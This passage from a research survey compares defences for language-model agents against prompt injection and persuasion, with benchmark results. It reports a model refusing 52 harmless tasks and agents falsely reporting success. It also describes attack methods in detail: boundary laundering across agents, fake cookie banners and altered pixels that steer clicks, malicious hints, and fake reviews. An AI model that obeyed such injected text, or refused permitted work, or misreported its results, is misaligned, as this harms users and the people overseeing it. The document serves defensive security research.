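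Approval by the user is one way to keep a tool in use, but it has to be specific. If Alice approves "the next message", an injected call can use up her approval to send private data, and her own reply never goes out. If she approves the exact text and recipient, the agent can send only that. (An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether a secret happens to match the text she approved.)

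### Leaks through the reader's answers

Dongol also applies relative security to agents split into a reader and a decider. Injected text can only make the reader give a wrong answer, so the definition compares the agent with a reference agent whose reader answers honestly.

Suppose the plan reads Alice's private notes and a stranger's email, asks the reader to draft a reply from both, and sends the reply to the stranger. An honest reply depends only on the email, but a manipulated reader can quote the notes in its draft, and the plan will send them. The notes leak even though the split has prevented any extra tool call.

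Labels like CaMeL's stop this leak. The draft depends partly on private notes, so the interpreter labels it private and the monitor refuses to send it. This works however the reader behaves, but only because the monitor refuses every reply, including honest ones. The notes can still leak if the attacker can see the contents of refused messages, for example in an error report.

Labels can also miss a leak. In another example, the plan asks the reader a question and sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so they pass the check on labels. A manipulated reader can base its answer on the private notes, so the stranger learns one bit about them. CaMeL has a stricter mode that is meant to close this channel by also labeling values according to the conditions they depend on, but Dongol does not model it.

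All of these verdicts are about leaks. An agent could pass the test of relative security even if an injected command made it do something harmful, such as buying the wrong kettle, as long as it revealed nothing to the attacker. Dongol also excludes systems of several agents and tools whose answers depend on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. Agents whose model picks each tool call as it goes are excluded too, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. This seems to exclude the shopping agent that Jacob and colleagues built, since its decider chooses what to do next after seeing the review scores.

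An agent built from secure parts is not necessarily secure. The agent that leaks Alice's account number is secure if it can only read emails or only fetch web pages, but it leaks the number when it can do both.

### Boundary laundering

Similarly, a system of agents can lack control-flow integrity even when each agent has it. The job-applicant attack described earlier worked even though all three agents ran CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted (in this case, the planted database entry) reaches the next agent as a trusted instruction. Taken alone, the notification agent behaved correctly, since its plan came entirely from its user's instruction, but that user was another agent.

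The attack doesn't require a database of secrets. In another of their tests, the user asks for feedback to be sent to Dora and Eve about their websites. One site contains an instruction to send a malicious link to somebody else. The orchestrator pastes the feedback into its request to a messaging agent, whose decider reads the instruction and adds the link to its plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if at least one tool returns untrusted data, even if every agent individually has the property. The proof assumes that the agents are reasonably flexible. For any tool, some user instruction must make the agent call it and report the result. For any two tools, some instruction must make the agent call one and use the result in what it passes to the other. An agent that takes orders from another counts as one of that agent's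 tools.

Take the agent that has the untrusted tool. If it has another agent under it, some instruction makes it call the tool and write the lower agent's orders from the result. Untrusted data have then shaped the lower agent's plan. If it has no agent under it, it must have one above it. Some instruction makes the upper agent ask for the tool's result and then call the same lower agent again, with orders based on that result. The lower agent's second plan then depends on untrusted data. (The job-applicant attack is a variant of this, in which the orchestrator passes the result to a different agent.)

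The proof shows that at least one instruction exposes the system, but not that every task does. Protecting each agent separately still has some value. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tried an older attack in which text in a public database makes an agent query a private one. This attack requires the agent to change its own plan, and it failed in all five trials with CaMeL.

Their remedy, separate channels for instructions and data, works by removing some of the flexibility that the proof relies on. The interpreter blocks any instruction to another agent that depends on a tool's output. The output can still determine which of two prepared instructions the orchestrator sends, but it can't supply any of their wording. However, the current implementation is built on CaMeL's interpreter, so it shares the labelling fault that Garby found, and tool output could still get into an instruction if the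 interpreter misses the dependency.

### Branch steering

Branch steering exploits steps that the plan already contains, such as CaMeL-NOVA's routine for dismissing cookie banners. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The reader finds the fake banner and returns its position, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. Control-flow integrity is intact, since the plan already included clicking on a cookie banner.

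When a plan handled cookies in the usual way, the attack always worked. Some plans escaped the simplest version because they looked specifically for a button, and an ordinary image advertisement cannot contain a real one. Advertising networks may check where an advertisement leads, so the attacker can make the first fake banner lead to a harmless site with laxer checks, where a second fake banner leads to the malicious page. The plan checks each new page for cookie banners but cannot detect that it is on the wrong page.

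CaMeL's policies are little help here because, although a policy can check the recipient of an email, the coordinates of a click don't show what it will do unless one also knows what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues therefore tried checking the reader's answers with other models. In one check, a second model compares the proposed click with the page's underlying structure, where an advertisement may be labeled. A fuller version adds a model from another company that looks at the screenshot.

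The structural check flagged 6 of 10 attacks that used an image advertisement. The fuller check flagged 5 of 10 attacks of a harder kind, which used advertisements that can contain their own page code. Both checks also raised false alarms on three of eight ordinary browser tasks, each attempted five times, always because they misclassified a real cookie banner as fake. Ten runs is a small sample, so the detection rates are rough, but a check that misses around half the attacks and interrupts more than a third of ordinary tasks would be hard to use in practice.

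Foerster and colleagues then got past the fuller check altogether. They altered the pixels of a banner on a medical website so that the reader, when asked for the site's natural products database, returned the position of a link to one particular drug. Its output included a plausible reason, that the drug counted as a natural product. The method requires access to the reader's internal workings, which an attacker has if the reader is an openly published model, as it was here.

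How much harm branch steering can do depends on the plan, because an attacker can't make the agent take an action that the plan doesn't include. Foerster and colleagues describe what an attacker would need for different goals. Sending the agent to the wrong site or making its task fail takes one false answer from the reader. Stealing money requires a plan that already includes a transfer, an agent that is logged in at the time, and at least two false answers that fit together, such as one for the recipient field and one for the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something and sends something.

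That greatly reduces what an attacker can do, but it helps a shopper less. The plan is already to order whichever kettle is judged best, so the agent can order the wrong one without departing from the plan.

### The limit for judgment

Qu and colleagues compared eleven defences by four properties. Instruction integrity means every action traces back to an instruction from the user. Data-flow integrity means data go only where their origin permits. Judgment integrity, defined earlier, means irrelevant changes to the evidence do not change the verdict. Tool integrity means a tool does only what it claims to do. In the table, "full" means the defence provably enforces the property, and "partial" means it relies on heuristics or covers only some attacks.

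| Defence | Instructions | Data flow | Judgment | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor and PIA-Detection, which filter out injected commands | partial | partial | partial | none |
| TaskShield, which checks tool calls against the user's goal | partial | partial | none | none |
| Progent, which applies written rules to tool calls | partial | guaranteed as far as the rules go | none | none |
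| DRIFT, which combines a planner, a validator and a filter | partial | partial | none | none |
| CaMeL | full | full | none | none |
| NemoClaw, which confines the agent to a sandbox | none | none | none | partial |
| SafeClaw-R, which checks actions and add-ons | partial | none | none | partial |
| IronClaw, SeClaw and SecureClaw, which combine several measures | partial | partial | partial | partial |

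The last five defences protect OpenClaw, an agent framework that runs add-ons written by its community. None of the eleven defences guarantees sound judgment, and CaMeL, which has the strongest guarantees about commands, does nothing to protect judgment. Even the "partial" entries overstate how well the defences protect it. PromptArmor protects a verdict when it finds and removes an explicit command, but it doesn't help against a slanted review that contains no command.

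A handoff might seem to do better, since the decider never sees the slanted text. Some simple algebra shows how far that goes. J(q, d) was the agent's decision on a query q and untrusted data d. Let r be the reader's extraction, so that r(d) is the handoff, and let S be the set of handoffs that the schema (the handoff's fixed format) allows. If g is the decider, then

J(q, d) = g(q, r(d)), with r(d) in S

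Whatever strangers write, the verdict has to be one that the decider would give for some handoff in S. This guarantee is useful, and when S is small, a designer can check every handoff in it. In Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, each of the two medians has at most 21 possible values. For a given product page and number of reviews, there are therefore at most 441 handoffs, so a designer can run the decider on every one and look for alarming verdicts.

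Suppose an attacker adds slanted content δ. If r(d ⊕ δ) = r(d), the decider receives the same handoff as before, so the slant has no effect on it. If the handoff changes, the verdict may still stay the same. For example, a decider that accepts any kettle with a score of at least 5 gives the same verdict when a score rises from 5 to 6. But for any two different handoffs, some possible decider would give different verdicts. Without knowing the decider, one can therefore be sure that the verdict won't change only if the slant doesn't change what the reader extracts. Putting a schema between the two models doesn't ensure this.

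The handoff can also lose something the decider needs. Suppose two sets of reviews, d₁ and d₂, call for different verdicts, but r(d₁) = r(d₂). Then g(q, r(d₁)) = g(q, r(d₂)), and at least one of the verdicts is wrong. For example, the reviewers in d₁ complain that the kettle's finish fades, and the reviewers in d₂ complain that its lid breaks off. Both complaints are about durability, and the reader gives both sets the same scores. A user who doesn't mind a faded kettle should buy in the first case and not in the second. No decider can get both right, however capable it is. If it buys with probability p when it sees those scores, it is right with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, which averages to one half.

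These two results place conflicting demands on the reader. To resist slant, the reader has to produce the same handoff with or without it, which is easier with a coarse schema. But the reader also has to produce different handoffs whenever the right verdict differs, so that the decider stays informed, and this takes a finer schema. To do both, the reader would have to know which differences between reviews matter for the user's question, which is already most of the judgment that the design was supposed to leave to the decider.

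### Seven reviews and a median

Ordinary software can supply some of the resistance. The shopping agent's decider works from the median support score, and a median is hard to move far with a few false values. Suppose the steel kettle has seven reviews, with scores of 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. An attacker replaces the lowest ones with tens:

| Scores replaced | Scores afterwards | Median |
|---|---|---|
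| 0 | 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 10, 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 6, 7, 8, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 |

If up to three of the seven are fake, the median is still a score that some honest reviewer's text earned, but an attacker with four fakes sets the median.

But one fake can be enough to change the decision. If the glass kettle has a median of 5.5, it ranks ahead of the steel kettle on the honest reviews, but changing the 3 to a 10 puts the steel kettle ahead. A decider that buys the kettle with the higher median then orders the wrong one, and the agent fails the condition for judgment integrity. If the glass kettle had a median of 7.5, the same attack would need three fakes. The median therefore protects the user less when the choice between products is closer.

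In practice, a seller is more likely to add reviews than to replace other people's. Adding four tens to the original seven scores raises the median from 5 to 7, and it takes eight to raise it to 10. Someone with a language model can easily write eight fake reviews.

The calculation also assumes that the reader scores each review separately. If it scores all seven in one pass, a command hidden in a single review could change every score, and taking the median would then make no difference.

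## Attacks stopped and tasks lost in benchmark experiments

A proof that injected text cannot add steps to a plan leaves open how many tasks the agent can still do. To find out, researchers run an agent with and without the split on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. They then add attacks, usually injected commands. Four benchmarks supply most of the results:

- AgentDojo has 97 office-style tasks in four simulated settings: a workspace, a Slack team, a bank account and travel bookings. It also has 35 attacker's goals, which reach the agent as commands in the results of its tool calls.
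- SWE-bench Lite has 300 real problem reports from public software projects. An agent succeeds if its patch passes the tests for that problem. For security experiments, researchers add a command to each report.
- AssetOpsBench has 141 tasks about industrial equipment, such as finding which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. One agent divides the work among four specialists, and a language model marks the result.
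- OSWorld has 369 tasks on a computer desktop, with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. Scripts check most of the results.

### Typed values

Jacob and colleagues tested their three agents with and without typed handoffs:

| Task | Model | Completion, no split | Completion, split | Attack success, no split | Attack success, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, 500 requests | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
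| Scheduling, 100 email threads | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, 180 reports | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Separating evidence gathering from judgment stopped every attack, as the design guarantees. It had no measurable effect on task completion in shopping and scheduling, where the differences were only three requests and one email thread.

The shopping result doesn't show that two scores per review preserve what a shopper needs to know. It comes from WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, which rewards an agent for buying something that matches a target product's attributes and price. WebShop has no reviews, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some. These reviews don't affect which product is the target, so an agent that ignored them might have done just as well.

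The scheduling result is more convincing. The agent succeeds only if it books a time when both people are free, and it has to learn the other person's free times from their emails. Each calendar has 10 to 30 one-hour events in a week of daytime slots, so a random guess would succeed roughly two times in three. The split agent succeeded 91% of the time, so the list of time slots evidently contained the information it needed.

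In bug fixing, the defense reduced the number of bugs fixed from 123 to 81, or 45.0%. Jacob and colleagues note that this is close to the 48.0% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, reaches undefended on SWE-bench Lite. But the undefended agent was hardly usable on reports from strangers. When a report ended with a plain request to create a file called pipipi.py, GPT-5.2 created it in 178 of 180 runs.

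### Hints, and an attack designed to beat them

*Twin Agent* reports a better trade for its short free-text hints. It covers 232 injected bug reports, AgentDojo, and 60 customer-management and finance tasks from a benchmark called DecodingTrust-Agent:

| Benchmark | Model | Design | Completion | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, injected | GPT-5.2 | No split | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| SWE-bench, injected | GPT-5.2 | Full isolation | 0% | 0% |
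| SWE-bench, injected | GPT-5.2 | Hints | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No split | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hints | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | No split | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | Hints | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | No split | 96.7% | 26.7% |
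| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Hints | 93.3% | 3.3% |

With full isolation, the agent fixed nothing, but short hints brought completion back to the undefended level. Typed handoffs lowered completion by 23 points on a similar set of bugs with the same model. The two experiments used different agents and selections of reports, so their results are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large. It suggests that a few words about the symptom help a programmer more than a form with the file, line numbers and type of bug.

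With hints, completion on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, while it rose in the other three settings. These sets of tasks are small, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

CaMeL's 30.9% also needs correcting, because the experiment saved computing by giving CaMeL's decider three tries to produce a working plan instead of the usual ten. CaMeL's developers reported about 35%. With either figure, the fixed plan lost between two-fifths and half of the tasks the undefended agent could do.

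All of these attacks used fixed texts. *Twin Agent* also includes a harder test for the bug-fixing agent, an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the defence. Another model wrote hints meant to make the decider create or delete a file, and revised them after seeing each response, for up to 100 rounds. The attacker then put one of the 20 resulting hints into each bug report, along with an instruction telling the reader to copy it out.

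In a separate test, the reader copied the malicious hint every time. The decider never obeyed a hint when tested on a single step, but it carried out the attack in 11 of 232 whole runs (4.7%). Malicious hints got past the filter at least once in 57 runs. In most of those, the decider checked the hint against the code and went on to look for the real bug.

The researchers ran the 11 failures five more times each, and none of the 55 new runs failed. They attributed the original failures to randomness in the model. That is plausible, but it doesn't make the attack harmless. Even if every rerun had a 4.7% chance of failing, 55 safe runs in a row would happen about 7% of the time. At that failure rate, an attacker who files 20 bug reports has a 62% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. A typed handoff blocks this attack because its fields can't hold the hint.

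### Plans fixed in advance

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured what CaMeL costs with five models. They ran it on AssetOpsBench, leaving out 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written, for example because the data for the requested dates did not exist. They also built MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo in which one agent directs two to four specialists. The table shows task completion when nobody attacks:

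| Model | AssetOpsBench, no split | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no split | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

(Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo figures cover only 45 of the 97 tasks, because it refused the other 52 even though they were harmless. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark's environment with attacks.)

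On AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to cope better with a fixed plan. But the 13.4 averages a loss of 5.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for Fable 5, which lost more than GPT-4.1 did. The trend is clearer on MultiAgentDojo, where the two strongest models lost 7 and 13 points, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 and 34.

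Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent needed a step that the decider had not foreseen when it wrote the plan. A less obvious failure occurs when a specialist agent cannot find the data the plan requests and returns similar data, such as readings for a neighbouring period. An agent that read the reply might notice the difference, but a program written in advance may use the wrong readings and give the user a normal-looking answer to a different question.

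The decider also has to write code that extracts values from tool results it hasn't seen. If the code is written for a list and the tool returns one long string, the program breaks. The tool descriptions in AgentDojo and AssetOpsBench don't give these formats, because an ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues added the formats to every description, as CaMeL's developers had done, and found this necessary for reasonable results. They consider it a small task that a developer does once for each set of tools. The losses in the table occurred even with the formats added.

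Using separate channels for instructions and data, which is meant to stop commands from crossing between agents, lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average. The drop was much larger for some models on MultiAgentDojo, where GPT-4.1 fell from 38.1% to 24.7%. The separate channels also stopped the few attacks that still succeeded against ordinary CaMeL (0.2% on average).

### Operating a computer blind

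Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA, whose decider plans every click without seeing the screen, keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld. This figure comes from 109 tasks, which appear to be the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without the split. With the split, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 62 of them, or 57%. A single attempt solved only 31, or 28%.

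Counting the best of five attempts assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. Foerster and colleagues call it an upper bound and note that the plans can run in parallel because none of them depends on an earlier failure. Running several attempts is fine on a test machine, but on a real one, several attempts to send an email or pay a bill could cause damage.

Even the undefended score is lower than it could be, because the researchers stopped the undefended agents after 15 steps to save time and money. Claude solved 37.7% of all tasks within that limit, compared with a published 58.1% at 50 steps.

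They also report an improvement of up to 19% for a small open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. This is the relative increase from 24.4% for one undefended attempt to 29.0% for the best of three attempts with the split. Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default. Without these, the undefended model solved about 60 of 339 tasks, and a single attempt with the split solved 51. So the improvement seems to come from the extra attempts.

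More detailed instructions recovered a good deal of the lost capability. With a generic prompt, the split agent solved 11 of the 60 tasks in the UI-TARS set in its best of three attempts. It solved 35 when the researchers added the observe, verify, act pattern and the ready-made routines to the decider's instructions. These additions don't weaken the protection, because they come from the developer.

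The choice of decider mattered much more than the choice of reader. Three different readers, the models that look at the screen and carry out the clicks, each completed between 65% and 68% of those 60 tasks in five attempts. Nine deciders varied widely on a smaller set of 17 tasks. GPT-5 completed the most, with 12, followed by Grok-4 with 10. The weaker deciders left out the fallback branches that a blind plan depends on.

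Token use depends on how often the system calls the decider. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version built on FIDES, which chooses one action at a time, did about as well in five attempts but used 29.6 times as many, because it resends the whole history to the decider at every step. Checking the reader's answers with other models, as a defence against branch steering, raised CaMeL-NOVA's token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent. The bug-fixing agent with hints costs about twice as much per bug as the undefended one.

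### Replanning from a list of reasons

Plans often fail for unforeseeable reasons, such as a missing file or a website that blocks the agent. The decider needs an explanation of what went wrong so that it can change the plan, but a free-text explanation could contain a command.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) replaces the explanation with a failure template. An agent that cannot finish its subtask picks a reason from a fixed list of a dozen, such as "input artifact absent" or "endpoint access denied". The decider receives only the reason and some suggested repairs. The decider can rerun the subtask, reword it, change its permissions or give it to another agent. It can also add or remove subtasks and change which results they receive. Software checks the new plan against the user's policy before anything runs.

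To test this, they built Cintra, a set of 14 tasks with an obstacle that the user's request doesn't mention, and 14 attacker's goals. The attacker here is stronger than a stranger who writes a review. It controls everything that one of the agents, the one that handles files, reports back. Each system went through 70 harmless runs and 820 attacks with each model:

| System | Model | Completion | Attack success |
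|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, no defence | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 65.0% |
| ControlValve, rules fixed beforehand | GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.3% | 30.2% |
| Kaer, free-text reports | GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.3% | 24.3% |
| Kaer, failure templates | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.3% | 7.7% |
| Magentic-One, no defence | GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.6% | 52.2% |
| ControlValve, rules fixed beforehand | GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.3% | 19.6% |
| Kaer, free-text reports | GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.0% | 23.7% |
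| Kaer, failure templates | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.7% | 12.0% |
| Magentic-One, no defence | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.3% | 49.9% |
| ControlValve, rules fixed beforehand | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.3% | 21.3% |
| Kaer, free-text reports | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.4% | 27.7% |
| Kaer, failure templates | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.4% | 20.1% |

The two versions of Kaer differ only in the information the decider receives about a failure, so comparing them isolates the effect of the templates. With GPT-5.6 Sol, templates cut successful attacks by about two-thirds and lowered completion by ten points. With GPT-5.6 Terra, they halved successful attacks, and completion was slightly higher. Compared with the undefended system, Kaer's smallest loss in completion was 13 points, and with DeepSeek it lost more than half of the tasks.

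The templates work well when the reason alone makes the repair obvious. If a website limits the number of requests, the decider can try again. If an agent lacks a capability, the decider can give the work to one that has it. But if an agent discovers that the data are somewhere else, it can't use the templates to tell the decider where. With both GPT models, Kaer solved the same 8 of the 14 tasks and rarely solved the others, most of which needed this kind of detail.

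Kaer also replans only after an agent reports a failure. In one task about customer complaints, the first plan left out some of the sources, but every agent reported success, so Kaer did not replan and the user got an incomplete summary. Agents running on DeepSeek often reported success when their results were wrong, which partly explains DeepSeek's low score.

Most of the attacks that still worked did not involve replanning. A malicious agent can claim success and put a command in its output, which the next agent reads in full and may obey using its own permissions. The malicious agent can also skip the work and answer "Done". Mallick and colleagues added a language model to check outputs. In runs where the malicious agent always claimed success, this raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% with both GPT models. Because the check relies on a language model's judgment,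 it lacks the guarantee that a fixed list provides.

### Whether planning everything first is enough

If most tasks don't require an agent to look at each result before choosing the next step, an agent with a fixed plan should do almost as well as one that plans step by step. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this claim on about 3,000 questions to be answered from databases and Wikipedia. One agent wrote all of its tool calls first and made a new plan only if a call failed. The other chose one call at a time and read every result. Both used the same tools, examples and models.

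The two agents were about equally accurate in most settings, and the one that planned ahead typically used between a third and half as many input tokens. But with Gemini 3 Flash on one set of database questions, the agent that planned ahead scored 84.5% and the step-by-step agent scored 69.1%, partly because the step-by-step agent kept repeating calls that had already failed. With Qwen3 on the Wikipedia questions, the step-by-step agent did better, scoring 61.5% to the other's 51.7%.

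Planning ahead works for a question such as whether Google has more employees than Instagram's parent company. The agent needs to look up the parent company, look up the number of employees at each company and compare the two numbers. It can write the whole plan without knowing that the parent company is Meta, because a later step can refer to the result of the first lookup.

But the agents in this experiment were not isolated. When a call failed, the model read the results so far and could try again up to eight times. In an isolated design, letting the decider read those results would expose it to an attacker's text, and an attacker who controls a source may be able to make the call fail. Otani and colleagues suspect that plans made in advance came to be seen as brittle because earlier studies gave agents no way to recover. If so, such plans depend heavily on recovery, and an isolated decider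 has to recover with much less information.

The result therefore supports fixed plans for well-defined questions over stable data, as long as the agent has a safe way to replan. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to keep an advantage in more exploratory tasks. Bug fixing seems to be one of these tasks, and full isolation scored zero on it.

### Training the model to resist instead

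Some of these experiments also support a rival view, that better-trained models will make separation unnecessary. Recent models are much better at ignoring commands in the material they read. On MultiAgentDojo, without a defense, 36.1% of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 therefore prevented no attacks on this benchmark, and it lowered task completion by 13 points. A developer who looked only at these figures would reasonably leave CaMeL out.

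A low attack success rate isn't always a sign of good training. Only 2.1% of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded, but the model also completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks, so it may often have been unable to do what the attacker wanted. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.5, which completed 86.6% of the ordinary tasks.

Zero successes in 949 attacks is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who reached 100,000 agents would hijack 400. The result also depends heavily on the test. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 10% of the time on DecodingTrust-Agent and at least 97% of the time in bug reports. A bug report is supposed to tell the agent what to change, so a request for a new file may look like part of the job. GPT-5.5 is a later model and might do better on bug reports, but a good score on office tasks doesn't show that it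 would.

More importantly, the attacks in MultiAgentDojo are fixed. Jacob and colleagues argue that filters and trained-in resistance often do well on fixed tests but fail against attackers who adapt to these defences, even attackers who can see only the model's outputs. They cite *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), which describes how stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise warn against treating GPT-5.5's score as a measure of general robustness. They point to a large public competition, reported by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues in March 2026, in which every frontier model failed to resist some attacks.

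The disagreement is partly about what counts as good enough. Training a model to resist attacks makes them less likely to work, but how much less depends on the attacker's skill and number of tries. A fixed plan prevents added steps whatever the attacker writes, but the agent completes fewer tasks. For an agent that summarises newsletters, a small chance of a successful attack may be acceptable, while losing a tenth of its tasks may not be. For an agent that can move money, the lost tasks are more likely to be acceptable than the risk of an attack.

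Better models also strengthen the case both for relying on a model's own resistance and for isolating it. They resist more attacks, and they tend to lose fewer points when a developer isolates them. GPT-5.5, for example, lost 5.4 points on AssetOpsBench. The hint design already combines the two approaches, because its safety depends on the decider resisting a short malicious hint.

Neither approach covers every threat to a group of agents. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared four defences, including Willison's dual-LLM pattern, against harmful requests from users, a compromised agent, and agents that secretly cooperate. None worked against all three. The dual-LLM pattern has no protection against harmful requests from users because its decider trusts the user.

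## Whether structured evidence protects AI judges from persuasion

Most of the attacks in these experiments were commands, so the experiments can't show whether giving the judge extracted evidence protects it from slanted text that contains no command, such as a flattering kettle review. Testing this would require one model to judge the same cases from the raw text and from extracted evidence, each with and without the slant. The handoff works if the slant changes the verdict less when the model judges from extracted evidence, and if the model stays as accurate on honest material as it is with the raw text.

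No published experiment seems to do all of this with a separate reader and a language model as the decider. A few studies come close by giving a model the same case in two forms. The remaining evidence is indirect. It shows which cues sway AI judges, and we can then consider whether a fixed schema would remove each cue, keep it, or leave the reader to be swayed instead.

### The same case in two forms

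Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop in which a model chooses one of eight products. They shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Three models from 2025 shopped from a picture of the page, and then from the same randomised data as a JSON list, a text format with named fields. The table shows how often a model would choose a product after one change, if it would otherwise choose it 10% of the time:

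| Model | Form | "Overall Pick" label | "Sponsored" label | Rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Page | 24.3% | 8.9% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | List | 58.4% | 5.4% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Page | 19.9% | 8.0% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | List | 55.6% | 1.8% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Page | 42.6% | 7.9% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | List | 72.7% | 8.9% | 16.4% |

The "Overall Pick" label had a much larger effect in the structured list, even though it carried no information about quality. Order also still affected Claude Sonnet 4, which chose a product about seven times as often at the top of the list as at the bottom. Instructing the model to ignore position barely changed this.

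The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure. The list had no images, and models given the list were prompted to choose and then briefly explain, while models given the page were prompted to compare the products before choosing. Either difference could have made the models rely on labels. Still, the result shows that putting evidence into fields isn't enough to protect the judge. If the schema has a field for the label, the judge still sees the label, with less other information to draw attention away from it. Leaving that field out of the schema would remove the effect.

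A clear criterion helped more than the format did. When the prompt for the list said that the user was price sensitive and that position should not matter, the "Overall Pick" label multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, down from 12.7, and by 1.1 for GPT-4.1, down from 11.3. But the models also gave much less weight to ratings, which wouldn't suit someone who wants a kettle that lasts.

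Extraction can remove most of a source with little effect on how many problems a judge catches. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests an AI judge that checks answers against a source. With only the relevant 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of its recall (the share of real problems it catches). With the evidence as a graph written out in text, recall rose from 0.927 to 0.979, but the judge raised 5.5 times as many false alarms as it did with the full source. The paper tests how much of a source a judge needs to see, not whether it resists persuasion, and some component still has to find the relevant 11%.

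*Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) deals with persuasion by witnesses who have a stake in the verdict. In its remedy, a model extracts facts from written records into a small schema, and ordinary code applies the organisation's policy to them. Giving the judging model the records as text did not give the same benefit, and the controls indicate that the benefit came from the code. This is encouraging for schemas but less so for language models as judges, because the code decides the verdict instead of the model. The remedy also requires a rule that someone can write as code, which may be possible for a refund policy but probably isn't for a request like "a kettle that will last".

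Structured evidence may add little protection when the decision rule is explicit. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models decisions in healthcare, finance and education. In one, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rule requires 680. They added either a vivid story of hardship or a neutral passage of about the same length. The difference in approvals had an effect size of 0.003, or about 0.15 percentage points if the approval rate is near 50%. When they put the story in the same JSON record as the facts, the shift was 2.3%, which was not statistically significant.

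Separating the story from the facts made little difference because the story had little effect either way. Chun and Elkins limit this finding to decisions with explicit rules, and they wrote the stories to contain nothing relevant to the decision. A direct instruction to approve regardless reversed decisions in seven of the eight models, so the models were not robust in general.

### Sales talk and paper reviews

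Judging a product or a paper leaves more room for persuasion than checking a credit score. In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description to appeal to AI shoppers, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model did the shopping. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the most successful one added 23.6 points.

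In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) let businesses in a simulated market lie. Some claimed fake awards, some invented satisfied customers, and some warned of food poisoning at their competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tactics almost completely, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them. GPT-4o and two small open models sent more money to the businesses that lied.

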